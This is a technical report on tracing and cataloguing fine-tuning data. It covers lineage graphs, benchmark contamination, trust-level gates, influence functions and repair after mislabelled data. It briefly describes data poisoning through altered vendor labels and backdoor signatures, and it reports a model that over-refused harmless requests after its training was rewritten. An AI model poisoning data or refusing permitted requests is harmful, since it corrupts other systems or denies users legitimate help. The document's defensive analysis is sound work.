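Public datasets for language models rarely come with records like these, but researchers have begun to reconstruct them. A team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built a large graph for *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that ranks public fine-tuning datasets.

The team used language models to trace each dataset's sources. One model reads the dataset's description on the hosting site Hugging Face and looks for links to papers, code and blog posts. Other models read those and extract the sources, excluding datasets mentioned only for comparison. For each source, they record how the dataset's makers used it, the passage that supports the connection and a confidence score. Another model merges duplicates and reconciles different names for the same dataset, and people review connections with low confidence scores. The process then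 repeats for every source found.

The team started from 70 highly ranked datasets and arrived at 411 datasets and 941 links. Many of the datasets share ancestors. The ten science datasets alone lead back to 331 datasets, about 80% of the number in the whole graph. MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, is a direct source for 16 other datasets, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a direct source for 13. A wrong answer in either could therefore reach a large part of the field.

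Some datasets also contained benchmark questions. The Big-Math collection included the Omni-MATH benchmark, and DeepCoder included a version of LiveCodeBench. Leaked test questions are easy to recognise, so they help trace how data passes from one dataset to another. Wrong labels can spread by the same routes.

In a follow-up, *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) started from 83 datasets and found 430, with 971 links between them. They searched the datasets' text for exact copies of benchmark questions. DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset, contained 3,502 of Omni-MATH's 4,406 questions (79%), and Big-Math contained 2,554 (58%). Caco-1.3M, built partly from both, contained 1,672 (38%), although its makers had never added Omni-MATH themselves. Several of those makers also wrote *Tracing the Roots*, so even specialists in the subject had inherited the questions unintentionally.

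The paper reports 19 contaminated datasets, but its detailed results list 19 dataset-benchmark pairs, which involve only 15 different datasets.

Li and colleagues also found that some datasets include the same source by more than one route. The collection open-instruct-v1 includes the dataset self_instruct both directly and through another dataset, Alpaca. By their measure of exact repetition, 46% of open-instruct-v1 is redundant. A wrong answer included twice has roughly twice the weight in training.

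### How reliable the reconstruction is

Neither *OpenDataArena* nor *Tracing the Roots* reports an error rate for the tracing. Human review of low-confidence links helps, but it doesn't catch wrong links that a language model rated as high-confidence. The method also can't find a source that a dataset's makers never mentioned.

Some of the published details look wrong. *OpenDataArena* gives one dataset 435 upstream sources, more than the 411 datasets in the entire graph, so the count probably includes some sources more than once. *Tracing the Roots* dates FineWeb, a collection of web text released in 2024, to September 2021. The method deletes any link whose source is newer than the dataset derived from it, so the early date could cause FineWeb to lose genuine sources.

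Measuring the error rate would not be difficult. If experts checked 100 randomly chosen links and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the links are false. To estimate how many links are missing, they could run the method on datasets whose makers have supplied a complete list of sources.

### Reconstructing lineage from content

*RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the questions themselves in 13 question-and-answer datasets for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and in five older collections that supplied much of the datasets' content.

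Some makers add instructions to every question, so the researchers first read 30 to 50 examples from each dataset by hand and removed differences in format. They then hashed each question and went through the datasets in order of release. They treated the first dataset to contain a question as its origin and listed each later appearance with its date and answer. For questions without an exact match, they used a language model to look for others with a similar meaning, then checked each proposed match. If too many questions were still unexplained, they looked for missing source datasets, added them and repeated the process.

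The sizes listed in the paper for the 18 collections add up to about 3.7 million rows, but the final index has 1,450,827 entries. Huang and colleagues traced over 99.7% of these to 20 original sources. Two sources, one of Chinese school problems and one of olympiad problems, account for 44%. The researchers also found 36,148 examples that closely matched questions from 14 mathematics benchmarks.

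The remaining 4,074 entries, or 0.28%, had no match. This figure measures coverage, not errors, since some of the matches could be wrong. A question's "source" can also be just the earliest place it appears among the datasets the researchers collected. For 5,294 questions, the original source is DAPO, itself one of the 13 RLVR datasets, so we learn little about who wrote the questions or their answers.

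Reading documentation can connect a dataset to sources that its makers rewrote beyond recognition, but only if the makers mentioned those sources. Comparing content can expose copying that nobody mentioned, though it may miss heavily rewritten text. Comparing content is more useful to a company that buys data, because vendors publish little. The company could hash every question in two vendors' deliveries. A large overlap would suggest that both had resold the same material, in which case their labels would not be independent evidence.

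### Filtering, rewriting and deduplication

Processing can make it impossible to trace rows to their source, even when the original records are good. Filtering interferes with tracing the least because the remaining rows keep their identifiers, although their row numbers and the file's hash change. The company should keep the rejected rows, with the reason for each rejection, in case the filter discarded correct labels, as NVIDIA's filter for HelpSteer3 could.

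Row-level records miss some influences. If a program fills in missing values with the average of a column, one wrong number can affect rows that do not derive from it. Belhajjame and colleagues save the whole input dataset before such steps so they can repeat the calculation. The thresholds in confident learning also depend on many rows.

Rewriting an example changes its hash, and whether an error survives depends on what the rewriter replaced. *Tracing the Roots* records the type of each link for this reason. Direct inclusion copies questions and answers, so it copies label errors. In distillation, a stronger model writes new answers to the old questions, and a vendor's wrong answer usually disappears. The wrong answer can still do harm if the developer uses it to filter the new ones, as with Nemotron-Cascade's reference answers. When a dataset's documentation is vague, the method may record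 direct inclusion by default, which would overstate how far label errors have spread.

A forward search can overestimate how many datasets contain material from a faulty source, as the science benchmark SciBench illustrates. Li and colleagues found nine datasets downstream of SciBench but reported exact copies of its questions in only two, Open-Platypus and OpenHermes-2.5. The other seven all descend from OpenHermes-2.5. Their makers may have removed the SciBench questions or reworded them, and exact matching cannot distinguish removal from rewording.

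Matching by meaning can also introduce errors, because it can pair questions that have different correct answers. In one pair that Huang and colleagues counted as a leak, a training question and a benchmark question describe the same number game on a row of nine cells. The training question asks for a formula, while the benchmark question adds a genie and asks for a specific number. Their similarity score is 0.9002, barely above the threshold of 0.9. A program that treated them as duplicates and kept one answer for both would mislabel one of them.

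Deduplication can also erase evidence of errors. Suppose the same Spanish ticket appears in batch A as "spam" and in another vendor's batch as "billing". A program that compares only the text will keep one copy. If it keeps A's copy, the company loses the correct label, and if the company later deletes everything from A, it loses the ticket too. Recording every source of the ticket and the label each one gave avoids both losses, and the company could have used the disagreement to notice the fifth vendor's mistake.

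Huang and colleagues' index stores answers in this way, and their quality score is higher for datasets whose questions have the same answers wherever they appear. Matching answers are much weaker evidence of correctness when they were all copied from one older collection.

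## Dataset catalogues with validation status and trust levels

A lineage graph can show where batch A went, but it doesn't stop an engineer from training on it again. Preventing that requires a catalogue that records a validation status and trust level for each dataset version, and training software that reads them before starting a job. Much existing catalogue software is for business data such as sales tables, and its quality marks often have little to do with whether labels are correct.

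### Quality marks in existing catalogues

The open-source catalogue OpenMetadata keeps a dataset's importance separate from its certification. *What are Tiers* describes its five tiers of importance. Tier 1 datasets are heavily used and affect revenue, reputation or regulatory compliance. Tier 5 is for unused datasets, which a company can periodically delete. Keeping importance separate is sensible because an important dataset can be full of errors. MATH, for example, would deserve a high tier because many other datasets draw on it, but that doesn't show its answers are right. A high-tier dataset whose labels haven't been checked is a good one to review first.

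Collate, a commercial product built on OpenMetadata, bases certification partly on importance in its examples. In Collate's *Governance Workflows*, a table with a description and an owner earns Gold if it has a Tier 1 tag, Silver if it has a Tier 2 tag, and Bronze if it has no tier tag. Batch A could therefore be Gold even though all its Spanish tickets have the wrong label. Customers can change the criteria, so a company could also require an expert to check the labels.

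A badge may not prove that its requirements were met. A 2022 version of Collibra's *Certification levels* requires a business report to have lineage back to its data source to reach Silver. But a report still gets Silver if someone skips the task of confirming the lineage and the report then passes a data-quality check.

Databricks, which sells data and AI software, lets organisations mark datasets as "certified" or "deprecated". According to its *Data discovery in Unity Catalog*, "certified" means that a dataset meets the organisation's standards, and "deprecated" means that it is outdated and people shouldn't use it. Both marks influence search results, so a mistaken certification may bring a faulty dataset more users. Organisations can also mark registered models, so they could deprecate a model along with its training data.

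DataHub, another catalogue, records the results of automatic checks called assertions. One type tests whether every value in a column belongs to an allowed set. If the allowed labels are "billing", "technical" and "spam", all 3,000 wrong labels in batch A will pass. DataHub also lets users set how many rows may fail before the check fails. With a limit of 1%, the check could pass even if 200 of batch A's 20,000 rows failed and those were all the rows about one product. Assertions can find misspelled labels and missing values, but someone still has to compare the labels with the tickets to find those that are valid but wrong.

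### A complete record for one batch

The record below shows what the company might know about batch A a week after delivery, before anyone has noticed the fault. Level 1 permits experiments only, level 2 permits models for use inside the company, and level 3 permits any training run, including for models that customers use.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Support tickets, batch A, version 1 |
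| Contents | 17,000 English and 3,000 Spanish tickets, labelled billing, technical or spam |
| Origin | Tickets from the company's help desk; labels from the fifth vendor, delivered 2 November 2026; vendor declares no subcontractors |
| Content hash | SHA-256 of the file as delivered |
| Guidelines | Company's version 1.2; vendor's own edited version not supplied |
| Annotator pool | 40 people, with an annotator code on each row; languages not stated |
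| Models used for labelling | Unknown; vendor declares none |
| Format check | Passed, 2 November |
| Expert check, English | 300 random labels, no errors, 9 November |
| Expert check, Spanish | Not done; no Spanish-speaking reviewer |
| Validation status | Partly validated |
| Trust level | 1 |
| Permitted uses | Experiments only; not for test sets |
| Owner | A named engineer on the support team |
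| Expiry | 9 May 2027, or on any change to the file or guidelines |
| Used in | Datasets 1 and 2 |

The most useful entry is "Not done", because if the catalogue had only one field for expert checks, the reviewer might have entered "passed", which would be true of the English tickets but badly misleading about the whole batch. The missing guidelines and unstated languages are also good reasons to look at the Spanish tickets first. Even without a Spanish speaker, the company could count the labels by language and find that every Spanish ticket is labelled "spam". Software could add a count like this to every record with almost no effort.

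Batch A is banned from test sets because a model trained on part of it and tested on the rest would be scored as correct for labelling Spanish tickets as spam.

### Who can raise or lower a level

Neither the vendor nor the team that wants to use a dataset should be able to raise its level. In Databricks, applying the certification tag requires a specific permission in addition to the right to tag the dataset, so a company can reserve certification for a small group of reviewers. A reviewer who raises a level should cite the check that justifies it. Batch A should stay at level 1 until someone who reads Spanish has checked a sample of the Spanish tickets. The NSA recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and a company could also require whoever changes a level to sign the change.

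Lowering a level should be much easier than raising one, because lowering one by mistake may delay a training run by a day or two, while raising one by mistake may let wrong labels reach customers. It therefore makes sense to let anyone who finds a problem lower the level immediately and have a reviewer confirm the change afterwards. The catalogue should log who made the change, partly so that no team can quietly hold up another team's project.

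Software can lower a dataset's trust level automatically in some cases, such as when a check fails, a record expires or a vendor changes its guidelines. A changed file is a new version and should start again at level 1, even if the change was a correction, because corrections can introduce errors. When a source's level drops, the catalogue can use the lineage graph to find everything made from that source and recalculate its level.

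### How software refuses a training job

A level has no effect on training unless software enforces it. Suppose an engineer submits a job to train a spam filter for customers on batch A. Before the job receives any data, the training system does four things:

1. It calculates the file's hash and finds the record with the same hash.
2. It confirms that neither this version nor any of its sources is in quarantine.
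3. It confirms that the record hasn't expired and that the checks are more recent than the file's last change.
4. It compares the dataset's trust level with the level required for the job's purpose.

Batch A passes the first three steps but fails the fourth, because a model for customers needs level 3. The system rejects the job and shows the engineer that the Spanish check is missing. This matters because an engineer who sees only "access denied" is more likely to look for a way around the system than to find a Spanish-speaking reviewer.

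Existing tools can do some of this. DataHub has a "circuit breaker" for Airflow, a program that runs the steps of a data pipeline in order. Slides from the 2022 Airflow Summit show the user giving the circuit breaker a list of datasets whose assertions it should check. According to Astronomer's *DataHubAssertionSensor*, it looks by default for assertions made after the dataset's last change, so an old pass doesn't count for a new file.

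The NSA recommends a similar safeguard against tampering. The system should verify a database's certificate each time a training run accesses the database. If verification fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. This would not have helped with batch A, because nobody had altered it since delivery.

Engineers can also bypass a gate by copying the file to a personal folder and training on the copy. To prevent this, the company has to configure its training machines to read data only through the gate. It also needs an official way to make exceptions, or people will invent their own. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes logging waivers for particular data sources, along with approvals to start large training runs. Each waiver should have a named approver and an end date, so that the exception doesn't become permanent.

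### The lowest-input rule and Biba's integrity model

When the company merges datasets, the catalogue has to assign a level to the result. The cautious rule takes the lowest level of any source:

*L*(mixture) = min(*L*(source 1), *L*(source 2), …)

If batch A is at level 1 and batch B is at level 3, dataset 1 gets level 1. Under the same rule, a model trained on dataset 1 gets level 1, and so does any training text the model generates. One reason to extend the rule to models is that, according to the NSA, inaccurate data can compromise the models trained on it and any others built on those.

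The rule has an ancestor in computer security. In the 1970s Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, proposed several policies to protect files on military computers from improper changes. Each program and file has an integrity level. Under his low-water-mark policy, a program that reads a less trustworthy file drops to that file's level:

*i*′(program) = min(*i*(program), *i*(file))

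From then on, the program can write only to files at or below its new level. For example, a merging script that starts at level 3 stays at level 3 after reading batch B but drops to level 1 after reading batch A, so it can then write the merged file only at level 1. The same limit applies to every program that handles the data later, so data from a low-level file can never end up in a high-level one.

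Biba's levels differ from trust levels in that he based a file's level on how much damage sabotaging it could do, not on how well anyone had checked its contents. His levels are therefore closer to OpenMetadata's tiers of importance.

Under a second policy, strict integrity, a high-level program can't read a low-level file. The gate for training jobs works this way. The refusal is inconvenient, but the job keeps its level and the engineer can choose another dataset.

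A third, the ring policy, lets programs read anything without losing their level. This is safe only if programs process their inputs correctly, an assumption stated in Purdue University's course slides. A catalogue needs a similar exception for corrections, because under a strict lowest-input rule no correction could raise a dataset above the level of its source. If two experts relabel every Spanish ticket in batch A, the new version should be able to earn a higher level because of their work.

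### When almost everything falls to the lowest level

The lowest-input rule has a serious practical problem, summed up in Portland State University slides (2008) as "Everything gets contaminated". Similarly, according to University of Illinois slides, in a version of Biba's policy where files rather than programs change level, all files soon reach the lowest level.

Suppose 5% of a company's source datasets are at level 1 and the rest are at level 3. If a mixture combines *k* sources chosen at random, the chance that none of them is at level 1 is about 0.95*ᵏ*:

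| Sources in the mixture | Chance of staying at level 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |

A mixture of ten datasets, each made from five different sources, has 50 sources. Public fine-tuning data can have a much longer ancestry, as in the OpenDataArena graph. The rule applies regardless of a source's size, so 100 unchecked rows would lower the trust level of a dataset with a million rows. Once nearly every mixture is at level 1, the level no longer helps anyone choose between them, and engineers will probably request waivers routinely.

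Biba also described a version that calculates the falling level but doesn't enforce it. A catalogue could likewise show the lowest input level as a warning and use a less drastic rule to decide which jobs to refuse.

### Levels by share or by slice

One less drastic rule ignores low-level rows if they make up only a small share of the mixture. Another applies the lowest-input rule separately to each slice. The table compares them on a dataset with 97,000 English tickets at level 3 and 3,000 unchecked Spanish tickets at level 1. The Spanish tickets are all wrongly labelled "spam".

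| Rule | Resulting level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest input | 1 | The gate blocks 97,000 well-checked tickets as well |
| Up to 5% low-level rows allowed | 3 | The model learns that Spanish tickets are spam |
| Lowest input within each slice | English 3, Spanish 1 | The model can train on the English tickets only |

The share rule fails here because the errors are concentrated in one slice, though it is reasonable when errors are scattered evenly. People can also get around it by adding good data. If 10% of a dataset's rows are at level 1, doubling its size with level-3 rows lowers the share to 5% without correcting any labels.

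The slice rule works better in this example, although the model will have no Spanish training examples and may handle Spanish tickets poorly. The rule's main weakness is that someone must think of each slice in advance. Language is an obvious choice, but few people would give refrigerated vans a separate level. A slice with many sources can also fall to level 1 as easily as a whole dataset can.

A compromise is to limit the share of rows with a low trust level within each slice, to 10% for example. If five vendors receive the Spanish tickets at random, the fifth labels about 20% of the slice, so the gate would refuse its rows until somebody checked them. This approach best fits the classifier experiments, which suggest that the proportion of wrong labels among similar examples matters more than the overall proportion. The 10% is arbitrary, and a company that hides tickets even at a low spam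 probability would need a stricter limit than one that only acts on the most likely category.

### Official and industry documents

Five documents are particularly relevant to these records, and only the EU AI Act is binding law.

*AI Data Security*, voluntary guidance the NSA published in May 2025, recommends a signed, append-only provenance database, a check that metadata is complete and consistent before training, and regular audits of training data. It also advises buyers to "strongly consider" requiring suppliers to certify that their data is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only data known to be compromised, the fifth vendor could honestly sign one without checking its Spanish labels.

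MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is also voluntary. It notes that developers of private datasets often hire outside labelling services, and that an attacker can poison the data by changing the labels those services produce. Among other defences, it recommends keeping a record of each dataset's source and every modification. The entry concerns attackers, but the same record would help the company trace an honest mistake.

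HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' information security, comes closest to requiring a catalogue. Its draft requirements include a catalogue of trusted data sources for training and fine-tuning, which the company must review at least every six months. A companion requirement calls for an inventory of the data's provenance and sensitivity. These rules apply only to organisations that seek the certification. A list of trusted sources also doesn't show whether a particular batch is any good, and a vendor can send many batches in six months. Recording sensitivity doesn't show whether the labels are correct either, because sensitivity concerns who may see the data.

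The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published minimum contents, explicitly not mandatory, for an AI "bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI system. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) reports that they include the provenance and sensitivity of datasets. The description of each model should also cover its lineage, such as the earlier model that developers fine-tuned or distilled to make it. If a supplier gives no version number for a model, whoever compiles the list should mark the version as unknown. Dataset catalogues would also benefit from marking unknown values, because a blank field could mean "none", "unknown" or "nobody asked".

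Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants, but probably not to a filter for support tickets. The article requires developers to manage how they collect, label and clean their data, and to document its origin. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. The article doesn't require a catalogue or trust levels, but developers would find it hard to show that they comply without similar records.

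These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### Bad batches from good vendors

One objection to trust levels is that a trusted vendor can still make mistakes, for example after hiring a new subcontractor or taking on work in a language it has never handled. Ten clean batches in a row are also weaker evidence than they look. If batches go wrong independently and at a constant rate, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of the vendor's batches are bad (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

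The company should therefore assign trust levels to batches rather than to vendors. A vendor's record can help decide how large a sample to check, but some of every batch should be checked. The record shouldn't carry over to a new language, subject or set of guidelines.

### Wrong metadata and outdated checks

Catalogue records can themselves be wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2023) audited the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A licence is one of the easier fields to verify, because the original is often in a public file. Records that are much harder to check, such as a vendor's statement that no annotator used a chatbot, may well be less reliable.

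A single field sometimes can't describe a mixed dataset. *IndustryLLM* (2026), on a model for industrial purchasing, describes a public dataset whose metadata lists two licences, one that permits commercial use and one that forbids it. The developers recorded both as properties of individual sources rather than assigning one licence to the whole dataset. For licences, the lowest-input rule is usually appropriate, because adding other data doesn't remove a restriction on the original rows.

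A catalogue can limit the damage from wrong metadata by recording who entered each fact and what evidence they had. "Vendor declares no subcontractors" is a more useful entry than "no subcontractors", because an investigator then knows whom to question. Reviewers can also check a random sample of catalogue records, as they do with labels.

Records can become outdated too. DataHub's circuit breaker catches one form of this by looking for checks made since the file last changed. But a label can become wrong while the file stays the same. "Three times" was the right number of European championships for Spain until July 2024, yet the circuit breaker would still treat a check from June 2024 as current if the file hadn't changed since. The record for batch A therefore has an expiry date as well as a hash. A batch about current events might need another check every few months, whereas one about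 school arithmetic could go years without one.

### The cost of keeping records

Airbnb's experience with business data suggests that strict certification is hard to apply to everything. In 2019 Airbnb began rebuilding its data warehouse to give important datasets clear owners and validate them routinely. HackerNoon's *Data Quality Score One Score to Rule Them All* says the company's certification process, Midas, included four reviews, covering a dataset's proposed design, quality checks, code and metric definitions. The article describes this as a heavy burden on staff. According to a reader's highlights from *Data Quality Score The Next Chapter of Data Quality at Airbnb*, Airbnb also found it difficult to extend such strict standards to all its data, and data producers asked for a lighter process.

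Airbnb's alternative was a score based on accuracy, reliability, stewardship and usability. A score takes less work than four reviews, but it lets good documentation make up for bad data. If the four parts have equal weight, a dataset with 20 out of 100 for accuracy and full marks for everything else scores 80. For training data, a company should require a minimum label accuracy, whatever the dataset's other scores.

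Cataloguing vendor batches is probably more manageable than the Airbnb example suggests. Software can fill in hashes, dates, row counts and lineage. Suppose a person needs half an hour for the remaining fields, and an expert takes five hours to check 300 tickets at one a minute. The record adds only 10% to the time spent on a check that a careful buyer would want anyway. A company with hundreds of small datasets could save more time by reserving expert checks for datasets in the highest tiers and leaving the rest at level 1.

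### Evidence that catalogues reduce harm

The direct case for catalogues relies more on reasoning than measurement. Collate lists better metadata among the benefits of its certification process but gives no figures. The NSA recommends tracking provenance but does not estimate how many errors this prevents.

Two studies offer indirect quantitative evidence about catalogues, though neither tested one. Zhu and Kang's models were more accurate after training on corrected examples, so a catalogue could help if it leads a company to correct more labels. Larson and Leach's results are a reason to base a validation status on human checks of a sample, not on confident learning alone. The case of the autism photographs shows how hard it is to find everything made from a faulty dataset without a register of its users, though a single case can't show how much a register would have helped.

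A company could test whether the catalogue improves tracing by secretly choosing several old batches, treating them as faulty, and asking two groups of engineers to find every dataset and model made from them, one group with the catalogue and one without. It would then compare how long each group took and how many models each missed. Whether the catalogue prevents harm is harder to measure, because companies that keep careful records probably check their labels more carefully too. The company could introduce the gate for some randomly chosen teams before others, then have experts check samples of the data each team trained on.

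## A scenario of mislabelled fine-tuning data, and ways to undo the damage

The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, uses three imaginary incidents to explain how organisations should respond when an AI system goes wrong. In one, Company D develops a base model and Company E fine-tunes it for Company F. Company E uses data from several sources, some of it mislabelled, and Company F's system makes wrong business decisions.

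The Approach Book gives two versions of what happens next. In the version without training records, the system's errors lead to incorrect instructions that damage Company F's relationship with a business partner. Company D says its base model has no problems, Company E has no logs of its additional training, and nobody finds the cause. Company F suspends its use of AI and concludes that AI is difficult to use.

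In the other version, Company E has kept its full training history and records of where its data came from. An "incident response AI" analyses the retraining logs and identifies the mislabelled data. Other software then isolates the affected components and corrects the model before any person intervenes. Company F goes on to use AI throughout its operations.

Both versions are hypothetical, and the AI Safety Institute calls the automatic repair the "ideal state". The institute doesn't explain how software would recognise wrong labels from the logs. A training log can show that Company E used a certain batch, but not that the labels in it are wrong. Automatic repair could also remove good data and leave the fault in place if the software identified the wrong batch.

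Even without Company E's logs, the companies could have tested Company D's claim by giving the base model the cases that Company F's system got wrong. If the base model handled them correctly, the fault probably arose later. If it couldn't do the task at all, an earlier fine-tuned version would be a better comparison.

The Approach Book does not say what the wrong labels were. Suppose Company E used the support tickets in batches A and B, so Company F's system treats every Spanish message as spam, including changes to orders from a Spanish supplier.

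### A playbook written for attacks

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, has published a playbook for poisoned training data. A playbook is a set sequence of actions for people or security software to carry out. The one in CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) has only two working steps. A program scans the training data for unusual labels or shifts in distribution, and a person compares the results with known poisoning patterns and judges whether poisoning is likely. CoSAI covers containment and recovery elsewhere, for AI incidents in general. Combined and adapted to Company F's problem, the steps could be:

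1. Confirm the fault. Company F collects new Spanish messages, has a Spanish speaker label them, and counts the system's mistakes.
2. Restrict the model. Company F sends Spanish messages to a person and keeps using the system for English.
3. Quarantine suspect batches. Company E does this for every batch with Spanish tickets and keeps an untouched copy of each.
4. Test the suspicion. Company E checks whether batch A caused the fault.
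5. Repair the model.
6. Retest the model on Spanish messages and on the work it did well before.
7. Notify everyone else who holds the data.

CoSAI defines data poisoning as deliberate, and parts of its advice don't suit mistakes. Its playbook tells the reviewer to look for patterns such as a backdoor's signature. Batch A has no such signature, so a reviewer might wrongly clear it. The scan could also miss the fault, because the Spanish labels look unusual only if the program breaks the labels down by language. If the vendor has made the same mistake in every delivery, there is no shift to detect. For a suspected mistake, it is better to read the vendor's guidelines and have a Spanish-speaking expert relabel a sample.

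The general advice includes blocking users, identifying the attacker and trying to reproduce the attack, none of which helps with an honest error. An investigator might also avoid alerting a suspected attacker, but Company E should contact the vendor immediately. The vendor can find out who told annotators to reject messages they couldn't read, when that began and which other deliveries it affected. Since the vendor has a contract to protect, Company E should ask for the written instructions as well as an explanation.

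Other parts of CoSAI's guidance suit mistakes well. CoSAI recommends copying the evidence before changing anything, returning the system to service in phases, and holding a review that does not assign blame. People are more likely to admit a mistake if they don't expect to be punished for it.

### Influence functions

Once Company E suspects batch A, it needs to know whether the batch really caused the fault. An influence function estimates how much one training example contributed to a model's output, without retraining the model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

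*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example and *z*′ is the output under investigation, such as the answer "spam" for a Spanish billing request. *L* is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to an answer. The gradient ∇*L* lists how the loss would change with a small change in each model parameter. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the current parameters, and its inverse converts the gradient for *z* into an estimate of how far *z* moved the parameters.

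A positive score means that removing *z* should make the output less likely, so *z* helped cause it. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in loss.

For example, suppose a model's only parameter sets the probability that a Spanish ticket is spam, and the model trains on 100 Spanish tickets, 80 wrongly labelled "spam" and 20 correctly labelled "not spam". The model learns a spam probability of 80%. For the output "spam", the formula gives each wrong label a score of +0.25 and each correct label a score of −1. Removing one wrong label should therefore raise the loss by 0.25 / 100, or 0.0025, and retraining on the other 99 tickets raises it by almost exactly that amount.

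Now suppose 99 of the 100 labels are wrong. Each wrong label scores only about 0.01 percentage points, because removing one of 99 identical mistakes would hardly change the model. Their sum predicts that removing all 99 would lower the spam probability from 99% to 98%. In fact, only the correct label would remain, and the probability would fall to zero. The formula estimates the effect of small changes, so it can badly underestimate an error that many examples share.

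Sindlinger and colleagues list several theoretical problems, including missed group effects. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely do. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The simplest approximation, GradSim, ignores the curvature, while K-FAC estimates it from the model's layers.

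For these reasons, the scores are more useful for ranking examples than for predicting the size of an effect. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale the gradients to the same length so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate the ranking. Company E could score all 100,000 tickets for several wrong outputs and count how many of the top 100 came from each batch. Batch A supplied 20% of the tickets, so finding 90 of its tickets in the top 100 would be a good reason to test it further.

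### How well influence functions find the cause

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. If the model trained on all the data learned it and the other model didn't, the removed sentences were probably responsible, and a good influence function should rank them among the most influential.

For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the construction, but for words such as "himself" the figure was at most 30% in the largest model, and for facts it was at most 35%. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

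The low figure for facts matters most to a buyer of written answers. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact. A search for the source of a wrong dose might return many answers that name the medicine but not the dose. Larger models do not clearly solve this. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases in that study.

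Keyword search found the sentences with "himself" and similar words perfectly, but did worse than influence functions on facts and most other constructions. It takes almost no compute, so an investigator should try it first.

Finding relevant examples also doesn't guarantee that deleting them will help. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters learned to admit that a question has no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then retrained the models without them. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what the influence scores predicted.

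When Luo and colleagues kept the same questions but rewrote the answers, the models' behaviour changed much more. Rewriting the selected examples also worked better than rewriting random ones, so the influence scores had identified useful examples to change. Deletion may have failed because other examples taught the same behaviour. For Company E, these results favour correcting labels over deleting rows. The comparison isn't exact, because Luo and colleagues replaced ordinary answers with explicit refusals, which probably affect a model more strongly than corrected ticket labels do.

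Rewriting also had a side effect in a test on refusing harmful requests. After the researchers rewrote the examples scored as most helpful, a model's score on one benchmark of harmful requests rose from 0.792 to 0.880. But its score on a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous fell from 0.516 to 0.252, because it refused too many of them.

Influence scores are also weak evidence in a dispute between companies. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about the data. Company E and the vendor should agree on a method before either runs it.

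### Retraining without the suspect batch

A more direct test is to repeat the fine-tuning without batch A and see whether the fault disappears. Company E should also retrain on all the data, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. A third version should leave out 20,000 random rows instead of batch A, in case the fault depends on the size of the dataset. If Company E runs each version three times and the fault disappears only in the runs without batch A, the evidence against the batch is strong.

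The test can still miss a mislabelled batch if another batch contains the same mistake. Suppose batch A has 1,500 wrongly labelled Spanish tickets, batch G has another 1,500, and other vendors supply 1,000 with correct labels. Removing either A or G still leaves 1,500 wrong labels against 1,000 correct ones, so the fault remains. Company E should therefore also add each suspect batch separately to a dataset it knows to be clean. Adding either A or G to the 1,000 correct tickets would reproduce the fault.

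Testing ten suspect batches with three runs each would take 30 fine-tuning runs, plus the comparison runs. To save compute, Company E can shorten the list of suspect batches with label counts, keyword searches and influence scores, and can try the tests on a smaller model first. A small model may not learn the mistake in the same way, though, so the final test should use the model that Company F uses.

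### Five ways to repair the model

The main repairs need different records and resources, and they treat undiscovered errors differently.

| Repair | What Company E needs | What happens to wrong labels nobody has found |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A version from before the bad data | They have no effect if the version predates them |
| Full retraining | The training data and enough computing power | The new model learns them again |
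| Retraining one shard | Separate models from the start, with a list of each model's data | They stay in the other models |
| Further training on corrected examples | Correct examples of the affected kind | They keep some influence unless the new examples outweigh it |
| Corrective unlearning | Usually some known bad examples | It depends on the method and the kind of error |

Rollback is the fastest repair if Company E has kept earlier versions. The restored version must predate training on batch A, not just the first complaint. CoSAI recommends returning to a secure version, but a version that nobody has tampered with can still contain a mistake. In the earlier example with three models, rolling back from model 3 to model 1 would keep the Spanish fault, because model 1 had already trained on batch A. Rollback also discards every improvement made since the restored version, so it may work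 best as a stopgap.

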